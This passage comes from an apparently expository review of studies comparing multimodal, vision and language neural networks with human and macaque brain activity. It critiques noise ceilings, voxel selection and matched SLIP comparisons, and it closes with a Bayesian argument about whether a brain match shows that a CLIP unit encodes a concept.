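Across the whole hippocampus, the noise ceiling was −0.012 ± 0.012, so the participants' RDMs had no measurable pattern in common for a model to match. In the other three regions, the ceiling was between 0.2 and 0.6.

Choksi and colleagues attribute this partly to the poorer quality of hippocampal scans and partly to how few hippocampal neurons respond to pictures. About 15 per cent of recorded cells respond to visual stimuli, they write, and about 5 per cent qualify as concept cells. They reasoned that only a few voxels would carry a visual signal, and looked for them as follows:

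1. They ranked each participant's voxels by their strongest response to any of the 50 pictures.
2. They recalculated the ceiling using only the top $N$ voxels, for many values of $N$.
3. They compared the result with the ceiling for $N$ voxels chosen at random.

The hippocampal ceiling stayed close to zero with random voxels, but with the most active voxels it peaked at about 30 voxels and then dropped sharply. The analysis therefore used the top 30 voxels in the hippocampus and, for a fair comparison, in the other regions too.

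They argue that this selection cannot favour any model, because it used only the brain data. This is mostly right, since they did not choose voxels for their resemblance to CLIP. If the 30 voxels contained only noise, every model should score about zero, but most scores were positive.

Choosing the $N$ at which a noisy estimate of the ceiling peaks still tends to make that estimate too high. Choksi and colleagues could have avoided this by using the 1,200 other pictures, or half of the 35 repeats, to choose the voxels and measuring the ceiling on the rest. An inflated ceiling would lower the normalised scores, so it cannot explain why the multimodal models did well, but it makes the evidence for a reliable signal look stronger than it is.

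The link between the 30 voxels and concept cells is also doubtful, because responsive cells can be rare without responsive voxels being rare. If a voxel contains 100,000 neurons and 15 per cent of neurons respond to pictures, scattered at random, nearly every voxel would contain between 14,700 and 15,300 responsive neurons. All the voxels should then respond about equally. If only 30 respond reliably, something else must set them apart, such as clusters of responsive cells, nearby blood vessels or signal from outside the hippocampus. The neighbouring parahippocampal cortex responds much more reliably to pictures. In the workshop paper, Choksi and colleagues do not report where in the hippocampus the 30 voxels were.

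They also tried another selection rule, using the response of the 30th hippocampal voxel as a threshold and keeping every voxel above it in the other regions. Depending on the participant, this gave 343 to 831 voxels in the visual region, 217 to 532 in the fusiform gyrus and 67 to 167 in the parahippocampal cortex. The results barely changed. But the hippocampus kept the same 30 voxels by design, so this check could not show whether the hippocampal result depends on them.

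### What it means to reach the noise ceiling

Choksi and colleagues conclude that the multimodal models could explain all the explainable variance in the hippocampus. This does not follow from their ceiling, which they define as the average correlation between participants' RDMs.

Suppose each participant's RDM consists of a pattern that everyone shares plus independent noise, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two participants' RDMs. Noise affects both of these RDMs. When we compare a participant with a model, noise affects only one, so a model that captured the shared pattern perfectly would have a correlation of $\sqrt\rho$, which is higher than $\rho$. For a model with a correlation of $r$, the share of the common pattern's variance that it explains is

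$$\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)^2=\frac{r^2}{\rho}.$$

A model whose correlation with participants equals the average correlation between them has $r=\rho$, so it explains a fraction $\rho$ of the explainable variance. If $\rho$ is 0.04, for example, a perfect model would score 0.20, and a model at this "ceiling" would explain only 4 per cent of the explainable variance. With five participants, Storrs and colleagues' lower bound, which compares each participant with the average of the others, would be only 0.076.

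A low ceiling is also easier to reach. If $\rho$ is 0.5, as it might be in a visual area, a model has to explain half of the shared variance to reach the ceiling. The multimodal models may have reached the ceiling only in the hippocampus because it was lowest there, not because they describe the hippocampus especially well.

Dividing by the ceiling rescales every model's hippocampal score by the same number, so it does not affect how the models compare within the hippocampus, including the multimodal group's lead over the vision group.

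### What a comparison of fifteen models can support

Choksi and colleagues do not say in the workshop paper whether their t-test treated each model as one observation or used a separate score for each model and participant, but the result is hard to generalise either way.

If each model counts once, the test compares four multimodal models with eight vision models. But the eight are not independent, since three are versions of the same adversarially trained network and another three are variations on training with restyled photographs. The vision group therefore contains about four kinds of model, and its average depends on how many versions of each the researchers included.

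Counting each combination of model and participant once gives 20 multimodal scores and 40 vision scores, but they all come from the same five brains. If these five people's scans happened to contain a pattern that suits models trained with captions, all four multimodal models would score higher together, and the test would wrongly treat their scores as independent evidence. Scanning more people would solve this problem, but adding more models would not.

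The result therefore supports only the conclusion that these four models, on average, matched the most active hippocampal voxels of these five people better than the other models did. The result would be stronger if the multimodal models had also beaten a combination of separate vision and language models. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* used this control for recordings from electrodes in the brain. It counted a site as integrating vision and language only if a multimodal model predicted the site's activity better than a vision model, a language model, and a linear combination of the two.

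### Did the experiment test for concept cells?

The participants saw only photographs, so the scans cannot show whether any part of the hippocampus responded similarly to a picture of something and to its name. A neuron that responds to a picture but not to the name would affect these scans in the same way as a concept cell, and Niediek and colleagues found that such neurons are more common than concept cells. Each of the 50 items was represented by a single photograph, so the analysis did not test whether different photographs of the same thing produced similar activity. The score also did not take into account CLIP's response to written words.

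Choksi and colleagues cite Goh and colleagues' work as evidence of concept-like units in CLIP, but they offer no comparable evidence for three other models in the multimodal group, VirTex, ICMLM and TSM. If those three lack such units, their good scores must have another cause, which could also explain CLIP's score. Showing that they do have such units would require examining the models' units.

### A text model can match the medial temporal lobe

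In a larger electrode study, *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, Wang, Brunner and colleagues (2026) compared the medial temporal lobe (MTL) with a text-only model. They showed 20 patients 500 ImageNet pictures from 50 categories and measured high-frequency electrical activity, which reflects the average firing of neurons around each electrode contact. In the hippocampus and amygdala, which they combined as the MTL, 285 recording channels responded to the pictures.

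To represent the pictures' meaning, they used a model called ALBEF to caption each one. They gave the captions to SGPT, a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, and built an RDM from the results. They built a visual RDM from a ResNet trained to label photographs.

In the MTL, 31 of the 285 channels (11 per cent) had RDMs that significantly matched the text model's, about twice as many as expected by chance. The number that matched the visual model was not significantly above chance. When Wang and colleagues combined the 31 channels, the resulting RDM had a rank correlation of 0.16 with the text model's. With a second set of 500 pictures, the correlation was 0.15.

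The correlation of 0.16 is probably too high, because Wang and colleagues had already chosen those 31 channels for their resemblance to the text model. Choksi and colleagues avoided this circularity. Wang and colleagues' correlation was still significant when they used every channel that responded to pictures, though, so the selection does not entirely explain it.

Wang and colleagues' results from single neurons are weaker. They recorded 1,770 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala, and report that 12 (10.17 per cent) matched the text model for the first set of pictures and 5 (9.43 per cent) for the second. These percentages imply totals of 118 and 53 neurons rather than 1,770. They give a p-value of 0.048 for the second set, but this is the probability of more than five matches among 53 neurons by chance. A p-value should include the observed result, and the probability of five or more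 matches is 0.12, which is not significant. The same correction raises the p-value for the first set from 0.006 to 0.015, which is still significant.

Some evidence also suggests that the match goes beyond appearance. For the first set of pictures, the average correlation between neurons and the text model was 0.14, and it fell only to 0.13 after Wang and colleagues controlled for the visual model (a ResNet) and for how memorable the pictures were. However, controlling for the ResNet removes only the visual similarities that it captured.

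Whether MTL activity reflects meaning more than appearance depends partly on the method. When Wang and colleagues used encoding models instead of RDMs, more MTL channels carried visual information (51) than semantic information (38), the reverse of the earlier order. But in high-resolution scans of eight other people, also analyzed with encoding models, more MTL voxels followed the text model than the visual one.

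SGPT matches the MTL well even though it processes only text and none of its units can respond to a photograph. A good match is therefore not enough to show that a model has multimodal neurons. A simpler explanation for the match is that pictures with similar meanings tend to produce similar MTL activity, so any model that groups pictures by meaning will match the MTL to some extent. Captions could teach CLIP to group pictures this way without giving it a unit for each concept.

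The study shows that the units being compared with the brain need not be multimodal themselves. It does not show that a model could match the MTL without relying on multimodal training, because ALBEF, which chose the words that SGPT received, learned from both images and text.

This may also explain why the language models did so badly in Choksi and colleagues' study. The sentences given to those models contained only a label, while ALBEF's captions described the particular picture. Every sentence also began with the same three words, which could have made the models' responses to different pictures more alike. Wang and colleagues did not test CLIP or any other multimodal model against the MTL, so their results cannot show whether such a model would have done better than SGPT.

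Two other studies compared nearby areas with models trained on only images or only text. At a meeting of the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, researchers reported neurons in the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe, that behaved like concept cells and showed signs of semantic coding when compared with language-model embeddings. *Increasing stimulus similarity drives nonmonotonic representational change in hippocampus* used 16 images synthesised from the highest layers of a vision model. Images more similar in the model produced more similar scans in the parahippocampal cortex (average correlation 0.125), but the correlation was not significant in the perirhinal or entorhinal cortex. This fits the idea that visual features explain less of the activity in parts of the MTL, although 16 images are too few to rule out a weak relationship.

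### Experiments with both pictures and captions

Mozafari, Reddy and VanRullen, who worked on the hippocampus study, later took part in an experiment that did present both formats. For *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* (2026), Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues scanned six people who each saw more than 8,000 photographs and written captions, one at a time. The researchers trained decoders to predict a model's features from a person's brain activity. They then tested how often the predicted features were closer to those of the right photograph or caption than to those of another, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

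Decoders trained only on scans of people reading captions identified photographs with 73 per cent accuracy, and those trained on scans of people viewing photographs identified captions with 68 per cent accuracy. This is direct evidence that some brain activity is similar for a scene and its description, and an experiment with photographs alone could not have provided it.

For decoders trained on both formats, the choice of model made little difference:

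| Best model of each type | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Multimodal (ImageBind) | 85.7% |
| Language (GPT2-large) | 85.3% |
| Vision (DINOv2) | 82.0% |

The multimodal model scored 0.4 percentage points higher than the language model, and each score had a margin of error of more than 2 points. If multimodal features were essential for matching activity shared by pictures and words, the multimodal model should have had a clear lead.

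These accuracies are for the whole brain, so they do not show what the hippocampus contributed. Nikolaus and colleagues also searched for the areas that supported decoding across formats, and found many, including the parahippocampal cortex. But they searched only the cortical surface, which excludes the hippocampus. The task may also have made the two formats look more alike, because participants had to notice when a caption matched the photograph before it. They might have pictured the scene while reading, or described the photograph to themselves.

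In a follow-up, *Attention increases the spread of modality-invariant information across the cortex* (2026), Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues reduced this problem by asking five of the same people to attend to only photographs or only captions. They report that some decoding across formats was still possible for items participants could ignore, including in a small area around the parahippocampal cortex, but that it was possible across much more of the cortex when participants paid attention. A brain area's apparent response to meaning can therefore change with the task, even when the stimuli stay the same. This study also searched only the cortical surface.

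Single-neuron data could support a more direct comparison than voxel data. *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie* provides recordings of 2,286 MTL neurons in 29 patients who watched *500 Days of Summer*, with labels for when each main character's face appears and when they speak. Researchers could use this dataset to test whether multimodal models predict these neurons' activity better than separate vision and language models do.

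## Does the advantage come from language training or from what accompanies it?

CLIP differs from an ordinary image classifier in other ways besides its use of text, so it could match the brain better for reasons unrelated to captions. Researchers have studied this mainly in the visual cortex, where scans are much more reliable than in the hippocampus. When they compare models that learned from the same images, most of CLIP's advantage disappears. The remaining advantage is mainly in visual areas that respond to people.

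Many reports of an advantage compare OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet trained on ImageNet. These two models differ in at least four ways:

- CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and the ResNet from about a million images.
- CLIP's images came from all over the internet, while ImageNet's are mostly photographs of one main object from a fixed list of categories.
- CLIP learned to match pairs, and the ResNet learned to choose a category.
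- CLIP learned from captions, and the ResNet from one-word or two-word labels.

ImageNet's labels are words that people chose, so the ResNet's training also involved language. A self-supervised model, which learns from images without labels or captions, is a cleaner control.

### How SLIP separates captions from data

Meta AI's SLIP models let researchers test the effect of captions separately. They are Vision Transformers that learned from the same 15 million captioned images, a dataset called YFCC15M, in three different ways:

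| Version | What the network learns to match | Uses captions |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Two altered copies of the same image | No |
| CLIP | An image and its caption | Yes |
| Combined | Both | Yes |

For the SimCLR version, a program makes two copies of each image, cropping them differently and changing their colours. The network learns to tell which copies come from the same image. The loss has nearly the same form as CLIP's, with a second copy of the image in place of the caption. The combined version adds the two losses.

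Let $S$ be a model's brain-similarity score, with subscripts for its training method and the size of its dataset. If the architecture stays the same, CLIP's lead over an ImageNet classifier splits into three parts:

$$S_{\text{CLIP, 400M}}-S_{\text{labels, 1M}}=\underbrace{S_{\text{CLIP, 400M}}-S_{\text{CLIP, 15M}}}_{\text{larger, more varied data}}+\underbrace{S_{\text{CLIP, 15M}}-S_{\text{SimCLR, 15M}}}_{\text{captions}}+\underbrace{S_{\text{SimCLR, 15M}}-S_{\text{labels, 1M}}}_{\text{other changes}}$$

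Only the part labelled "captions" is evidence about language, and SLIP provides a direct way to measure it. Replacing SimCLR with CLIP adds captions but also removes the SimCLR task. Comparing SimCLR with the combined version, which keeps that task, avoids this problem.

The equation measures the effect of captions with 15 million images, and the effect could be larger with 400 million. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) found that captions helped a model learn features useful for new classification tasks when the dataset was large enough and the captions were descriptive and consistent, but could be harmful otherwise. Many YFCC15M captions are just titles that photographers gave their pictures, so SLIP's results may underestimate what captions contributed to OpenAI's model.

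### What remains in human visual cortex

Most of this research uses the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a high-resolution scanner. The photographs come from COCO, a collection in which each picture has five captions by different people.

Wang, Kay and colleagues (2023), in *Better models of human high-level visual cortex emerge from natural language supervision*, built encoding models from the activations of CLIP's ResNet-50. In the best-predicted voxel, these models explained 79 per cent of the variance in responses to new photographs. CLIP also predicted responses in high-level visual areas substantially better than an ImageNet ResNet did.

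The explanation for this result changed between versions of the paper. The 2022 preprint, *Incorporating natural language into vision models improves prediction and understanding*, attributed CLIP's success to captions in its abstract. The published version added comparisons that controlled for the size and diversity of the training data, and its title credits "a large and diverse dataset" as well as language. The instructions in the paper's code repository, *clip2brain* on GitHub, direct users to SLIP's models for these comparisons.

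Wang, Kay and colleagues concluded that language input affected the predictions more than dataset size or diversity did. But Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), discussing the same comparison in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, note that the CLIP-style model lost some of its advantage when the training data were the same. The remaining advantage was mainly in the extrastriate body area and the fusiform face area, which respond to bodies and faces. Both accounts can be right if captions matter more than data in these areas but make little difference elsewhere.

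In *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023) also used SLIP and reached a more negative conclusion. With architecture and dataset held constant, they found no evidence that captions improved predictions of activity in the human visual system.

These results may differ partly because an average over a large region can hide a local effect. Suppose captions raise the correlation between predicted and measured responses by 0.05 in 5 per cent of a region's voxels and have no effect in the rest. The regional average would rise by only 0.0025, which is far too small to notice when scores vary by several hundredths between models.

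The same group then ran a much larger comparison, of 224 models, in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024). They found that models trained to match images with captions predicted responses in visual cortex about as well as models trained to match images with images, when other factors were held constant. The training images made the largest and most consistent difference. This supports the view that CLIP's training data explain much of its advantage.

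Many quite different models got similar scores, as in Storrs and colleagues' smaller study. Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible. If so, training on captions could change a network without affecting the scores.

Human ratings of pictures suggest that captions teach a network something relevant to people, though it has little effect on the network's average match with visual cortex. In the 2023 study, captions clearly improved predictions of how people said pictures made them feel, but not predictions of brain activity. In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) studied such ratings with 180 models and two sets of pictures. People had rated both sets for beauty and one set also for how pleasant and how arousing the pictures were. SLIP's caption-trained models again predicted the ratings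 better than the matched vision-only model.

### The same comparison in monkeys

If CLIP or a language model predicts human visual cortex well because language has shaped that cortex, the same models should predict visual cortex less well in an animal without language. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, tested this with rhesus macaques and called the test the "monkey razor".

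They used 1,000 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Four people had seen all of them at least three times in a scanner. Six macaques saw the same photographs for 150 milliseconds each while electrodes recorded from neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT) in five animals and in primary visual cortex (V1) in the sixth. For the people, the high-level region was occipitotemporal cortex, which includes the human counterpart of IT.

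The researchers tested 13 self-supervised vision models, 10 multimodal models, including versions of CLIP and SLIP, and 16 language models. The vision and multimodal models received the photographs. The language models received five captions for each photograph, and the researchers averaged the resulting embeddings. They fitted encoding models on 500 photographs and tested them on the other 500. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured responses:

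| Species and region | Vision | Language | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, high-level visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque, high-level visual cortex (IT) | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human, early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque, early visual cortex (V1) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

Multimodal models predicted human high-level cortex no better than vision models did, although OpenAI's CLIP had far more training data than most vision models. The language models predicted macaque IT about as well as they predicted the human region, even though macaques have no language. They predicted early visual cortex poorly, which shows that they don't fit all brain data well.

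Language models that predicted human cortex better also tended to predict macaque cortex better, with a rank correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for vision models. Any explanation of why some language models predict human cortex better than others therefore has to work for macaques as well.

### Is there a part that only language explains in humans?

The language models did fall further behind the vision models in macaques (0.338 against 0.441) than in people (0.332 against 0.365). To find out whether language accounts for this, Conwell and colleagues divided up the explained variance. They predicted human activity from macaque activity ($M$), the best vision model ($V$) and the best language model ($L$), using each predictor alone, each pair and all three together. The variance that only the language model explains is the amount lost when it is left out:

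$$U_L=R^2_{MVL}-R^2_{MV}.$$

They calculated $U_M$ and $U_V$ in the same way. The part that all three predictors explain in common is

$$C_{MVL}=R^2_M+R^2_V+R^2_L-2R^2_{MVL}+U_M+U_V+U_L,$$

and subtraction gives the parts that exactly two predictors share. The researchers then repeated the analysis in the other direction, predicting macaque activity from human activity and the same two models. Each column shows shares of the variance that the three predictors explained together:

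| Explained by | Human activity | Macaque activity |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model only | 18.4% | 11.8% |
| Language model only | 14.6% | About 0% |
| Other species only | About 0% | About 0% |
| Other species and vision model | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| Other species and language model | 12.1% | 25.4% |
| Both models | About 0% | 13.1% |
| All three | 46.6% | 38.2% |

Macaque activity accounted for 67 per cent of the explained variance in the human data, all of which was shared with at least one of the models. The remaining 33 per cent was specific to humans. If language caused the difference between the species, the language model should explain more of this human-specific variance than the vision model does. It explained slightly less, 14.6 per cent against 18.4 per cent. Conwell and colleagues conclude that language models probably predict visual cortex because language reflects the structure of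 the visual world, not because language has reshaped human vision.

This is strong evidence against treating a good fit as a sign of language in the brain, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. The language model explained 14.6 per cent of the human variance on its own and almost none of the macaque variance, as one would expect if language had some influence on human visual cortex. The difference could also have other causes. The human brain scans measured activity over seconds and included feedback from other regions, while the macaque recordings covered a fraction of a second. The macaques had also seen far fewer kinds of scenes.

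In people, the part of the advantage specific to language was larger towards the front and side of the visual cortex, particularly in the extrastriate body area. An advantage also remained there in Wang, Kay and colleagues' comparison, which used different models.

### Shared structure in images and text

Models can learn similar things from images and text because both describe the same world. Photographs of surfers usually show the sea, and sentences about surfers often mention waves. A vision model can learn this connection from pixels and a language model from words, so both will place a surfing scene closer to a beach than to a kitchen. If the brain does the same, both models will match it, even though the vision model hasn't learned from text and the language model hasn't learned from images.

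Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, offer a similar explanation for their results, suggesting that language models reflect "statistical regularities of the world" learned from text. They gave the COCO captions to a language model, MPNet, and found that its embeddings predicted activity across high-level visual cortex as people looked at the photographs. Full captions predicted this activity better than lists of the objects present, or than the captions' nouns or verbs alone. Scrambling the word order hardly changed MPNet's embeddings, which had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original captions.

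Similarity judgements support the same conclusion. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged the similarity of photographs or of their captions. Researchers used the judgements to model the brain activity of eight other people looking at the photographs. The match peaked at a correlation of 0.363 for judgements of photographs and 0.353 for judgements of captions, in much the same visual areas.

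This explanation has limits. The captions in these experiments describe what is visible, and Conwell and colleagues cite evidence that language models predict visual cortex responses less well from descriptions of abstract properties or events unfolding over time. They also note that vision and language models may resemble each other partly because both are trained on data from the internet.

Captions can still help in training despite this shared structure. Doerig and colleagues trained networks on 48,000 photographs to predict either MPNet's embeddings of the captions or a list of the object categories in the picture. They trained ten networks for each target and kept the architecture, images and random starting weights the same across the two targets. The networks trained on caption embeddings matched high-level visual areas significantly better than those trained on categories. They also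 matched the ventral and parietal visual regions better than 13 widely used models, including CLIP, although most of those models had learned from over a million images.

This advantage for language is well controlled against category labels, but not against images alone. A caption embedding contains much more information than a list of categories. The researchers could recover the categories about as well from the caption-trained networks as from the category-trained ones, but they recovered the caption embeddings less well from the category-trained networks. Training on an equally informative target that doesn't come from language might work just as well.

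The result is compatible with Conwell and colleagues' SLIP comparison, which showed no caption effect. Captions may help a network find useful features from few images, while a self-supervised network may need more images to find similar ones. If so, captions would be an efficient way to learn a brain-like representation, but not the only way.

### Evidence from stroke patients

Chen and colleagues present the best case that CLIP's match involves language in the brain itself. They compared three ResNet-50 models: CLIP, a classifier trained on labels, and MoCo, which learns from images alone in much the same way as SimCLR. They used RSA on four sets of scans of the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, the underside of the visual system:

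| Participants | Pictures | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 26 hearing people | 95 objects | Name them aloud |
| 32 people deaf from early life | The same 95 objects | Name them in sign language |
| 33 hearing people | 14 fruits and vegetables, in grey | Judge whether each is usually red |
| 3 hearing people | 720 kinds of object, 12 pictures each | Spot artificial images |

In all four groups, CLIP matched some of the brain's structure that neither of the other models matched. In the three larger groups, this effect was stronger in the left hemisphere, where most people's language areas are.

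This does not contradict Conwell and colleagues' finding of equal scores, because Chen and colleagues measured a partial correlation. With one control model, it is

$$r_{BC\cdot M}=\frac{r_{BC}-r_{BM}\,r_{CM}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{BM}^2)(1-r_{CM}^2)}},$$

where $B$, $C$ and $M$ stand for the distances in the brain, CLIP and MoCo. Suppose CLIP and MoCo each have a correlation of 0.10 with the brain and of 0.5 with each other, which is typical of the models in this study. CLIP's partial correlation would be 0.058, and so would MoCo's. Each model would match something that the other missed, but neither would match the brain better overall.

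A unique contribution from CLIP could come from its larger dataset rather than its language training, so Chen and colleagues looked for a connection with language in people with brain damage. Thirty-three stroke patients did the task with fruits and vegetables and were 90 per cent accurate, close to the 92 per cent of healthy participants. The researchers used diffusion MRI, which measures water movement in the brain's white matter, to estimate how intact the connections were between the visual cortex and six language areas.

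The connection between the left visual cortex and the left angular gyrus, an area involved in combining meanings, stood out. After controlling for total damage, patients with a more intact connection had a stronger CLIP-specific match (r = 0.41) and a weaker MoCo-specific match (r = −0.51). Connections from the left visual cortex to the right angular gyrus showed no such relationship (−0.12 for CLIP and 0.12 for MoCo).

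CLIP's training data were the same in every patient comparison, so the size of that data alone cannot explain why CLIP's fit varied with damage to this connection. Chen and colleagues suggest that the language area influences the visual cortex while a person looks at a picture, or that the visual cortex becomes more purely visual in the months after losing the connection.

The statistical evidence is weaker than this account suggests. The p-value for the connection to the left angular gyrus was 0.020, but the researchers tested six connections without correcting for this. Multiplying the p-value by six, a simple correction, gives 0.12. The RSA also used only 14 pictures, or 91 pairs. Stroke does not damage connections at random, so other differences between patients could contribute to the result. However, a separate search of the whole brain's wiring also found an effect near the left angular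 gyrus.

### Does the patient result survive matching the data?

Chen and colleagues repeated their analyses with CLIP and SimCLR models that were both trained on YFCC15M. In healthy people, CLIP's unique contribution remained significant in two of the four datasets (the fruits and vegetables, and the 720 kinds of object) but disappeared in both groups that named the 95 objects. The left-sided pattern, which had been one reason for linking CLIP's contribution to language, also disappeared.

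The patient result held up better. With the visual cortex in both hemispheres included, the correlation between the connection to the left angular gyrus and CLIP's unique match was 0.34, down from 0.47 with OpenAI's model. The p-value was 0.028 in a one-tailed test, which counts only effects in the predicted direction, so a two-tailed test would give about 0.056. For the right angular gyrus, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. With 33 patients, a gap this large could easily arise by chance, so the matched analysis does not show that the effect is specific to the language side of the brain.

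Chen and colleagues point out that matching the models' training data puts CLIP at a disadvantage. Without training on ImageNet's categories, OpenAI's CLIP classifies 76.2 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but a version trained on YFCC15M classifies only 40.4 per cent correctly. They recommend training the control models on datasets as large as OpenAI's. This is a fair reason not to treat the 15-million-image comparison as final, but it is not evidence that captions would make a larger difference with datasets of that size.

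### Films and concept words

Matched SLIP models have also shown an advantage outside the visual cortex. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* reports recordings from 1,090 electrodes in seven young epilepsy patients who watched films. The researchers predicted brain activity around the start of spoken words and around cuts to new scenes. They gave the film frames to the image encoders of SLIP's SimCLR and combined versions and compared the two.

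The combined version was significantly better at 218 electrodes (20 per cent) for spoken words, with an average gain in correlation of 0.046, and at 73 (7 per cent) for scene cuts, with an average gain of 0.024. It was better for both kinds of event at only 28 electrodes (2.6 per cent). These tests counted only electrodes where the combined version was better, so they do not show how many were better for SimCLR.

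Most of the electrodes whose activity was better predicted by multimodal models were around the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and others were in the frontal lobe. The patients heard dialogue while they watched, so some of this activity was presumably a response to speech. A network trained with captions may predict such activity because its features for a frame are related to what people say about similar scenes. This supports the idea that language training improves predictions in areas that combine sight and speech, a possibility the photograph experiments could not test.

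In *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) asked the reverse question, whether adding images to a language model improves its match with the brain. They used scans of 16 people who thought about 180 words, such as names of objects and actions. Each word appeared in six sentences and with six pictures. They used RSA to compare how well six multimodal models and four language models matched activity in the brain's language and visual networks.

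Multimodal models generally did better in both conditions. This is unsurprising with pictures, because the language models received only the word. The advantage with sentences is more informative, because neither group received a useful picture. But further tests indicated that only some models, such as LXMERT and IDEFICS2, had learned more human-like concepts in training. Others depended heavily on the context given with the word. An earlier study by two of the same researchers used isolated nouns and found an advantage for language models instead.

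*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) used the same scans and reports that both language-only and multimodal models predicted activity better in areas that responded consistently to a concept, whether it appeared in a sentence, among related words or in a picture. A model can therefore match these areas well without multimodal training.

### Newer models, and the distance to the hippocampus

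*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2026) extends the photograph results to newer vision models. It tested 17 vision models, including CLIP and the self-supervised DINOv2, and 14 language models on the Natural Scenes Dataset. The CLIP models' overall pattern of matches across the cortex was similar in kind to that of the other vision models. Because the models were trained on different data, the comparison does not isolate the effect of captions, but it shows no special resemblance between CLIP and the brain.

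The language models mainly matched activity in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, where they did better than the vision models. Activity there depended strongly on whether a scene contained people or animals. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla removed the main dimension that people's brains shared in this area, which separated scenes with living things from scenes without them. Agreement between people then fell by 30 per cent, compared with 8 per cent when they applied the same procedure to early visual cortex.

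This helps explain why the effects of language keep appearing in nearby areas. Captions usually mention people and what they are doing, so training on them may lead a network to represent actions and social situations more strongly than a self-supervised network does. About two-thirds of the COCO photographs in the study showed people or animals, which makes this effect easy to detect. An advantage of this kind concerns broad features of a scene, such as whether someone is in it, rather than who that person is.

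The matched comparisons support a small effect of captions in body- and face-selective visual areas and possibly around the temporoparietal junction. Captions make little or no difference to the average score across high-level visual cortex as a whole. There is some evidence that CLIP's remaining unique match depends on connections with language areas, but it comes from one small group of patients.

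None of the matched comparisons reports an effect of captions in the hippocampus, and the results from neighbouring cortex are not encouraging. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP had a unique match extending into the parahippocampal gyrus in the people who saw 720 kinds of object, but they do not list that area for the matched models. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla found that vision models matched parahippocampal areas well, while language models showed no match there.

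Dataset size may not explain the result of Choksi and colleagues' hippocampal study, because VirTex, one of the multimodal models, was trained on about a tenth as many images as ImageNet contains. But the study did not compare versions of one model trained on the same images with and without captions. Running SLIP's three versions on the study's 50 photographs would provide that comparison without scanning anyone again.

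## Is multimodality a confound or part of what a concept detector is?

Suppose the missing comparison shows that captions improve the match with the hippocampus when the images and architecture are held constant. Researchers still won't know whether unit 244 encodes Spider-Man, because captions could improve the match and produce multimodal neurons through separate mechanisms.

### Captions as a common cause

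Training on captions can make a network group pictures by meaning, which alone could improve its match with the hippocampus. It also favors similar responses to a photograph of a spider and the written word "spider", which could produce units such as 244. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* suggests that CLIP's abstract features might be "the natural result of aligning vision and text".

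If captions have both effects, models with high scores will tend to have multimodal neurons even if the neurons contribute nothing to the scores. The captions are then a common cause that confounds any attempt to infer the neurons from the score. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* that overlooked confounds can also make language models appear to match the brain.

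If learning from captions is a common cause of Spider-Man units and high scores, a high score's value as evidence for the unit depends on what we already know about the model. In an invented example, half of all models learned from captions, and 30 per cent of these have a Spider-Man unit, compared with 5 per cent of the others. A model that learned from captions has an 80 per cent chance of a high score, and any other model has a 20 per cent chance.

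A model picked at random has a 17.5 per cent chance of having a Spider-Man unit. A high score raises that to 25 per cent, because it is evidence that the model learned from captions. But we already know that CLIP learned from captions, so its chance is 30 per cent both before and after we see the score.

### How much should a high score change our minds?

Let $U$ mean that the unit encodes the concept, and $S$ that the multimodal model outscores vision-only models. Bayes' rule gives

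$$\frac{P(U\mid S)}{P(\neg U\mid S)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(\neg U)}\times\frac{P(S\mid U)}{P(S\mid\neg U)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor. It compares how probable the result is if the unit encodes the concept with how probable it is if the unit does not. The numbers below are also invented, and all start from a 0.30 probability that the unit encodes the concept:

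| Chance of outscoring vision-only models if the unit encodes the concept | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the unit encodes the concept, after the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.90 |

A match with the hippocampus should make us confident about the Spider-Man unit only if the match would be very unlikely without that unit. This is implausible because the unit is one of about 2,560, and especially because rotating the whole layer would leave the usual scores almost unchanged. Different CLIP models also have units for different people, and there is no reason to expect models without a Spider-Man unit to match the hippocampus much worse.

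A likelihood ratio above 1 also means that the opposite result should lower the probability. If the chances are 0.8 and 0.5, a failure to outscore vision-only models should reduce it from 0.30 to 0.15. But if Choksi and colleagues had found no advantage for multimodal models, few people would have halved their confidence that unit 244 encodes Spider-Man. They would more likely have blamed the noisy scans. Anyone who would have dismissed a failure in this way cannot treat the success as evidence that the unit encodes Spider-Man.

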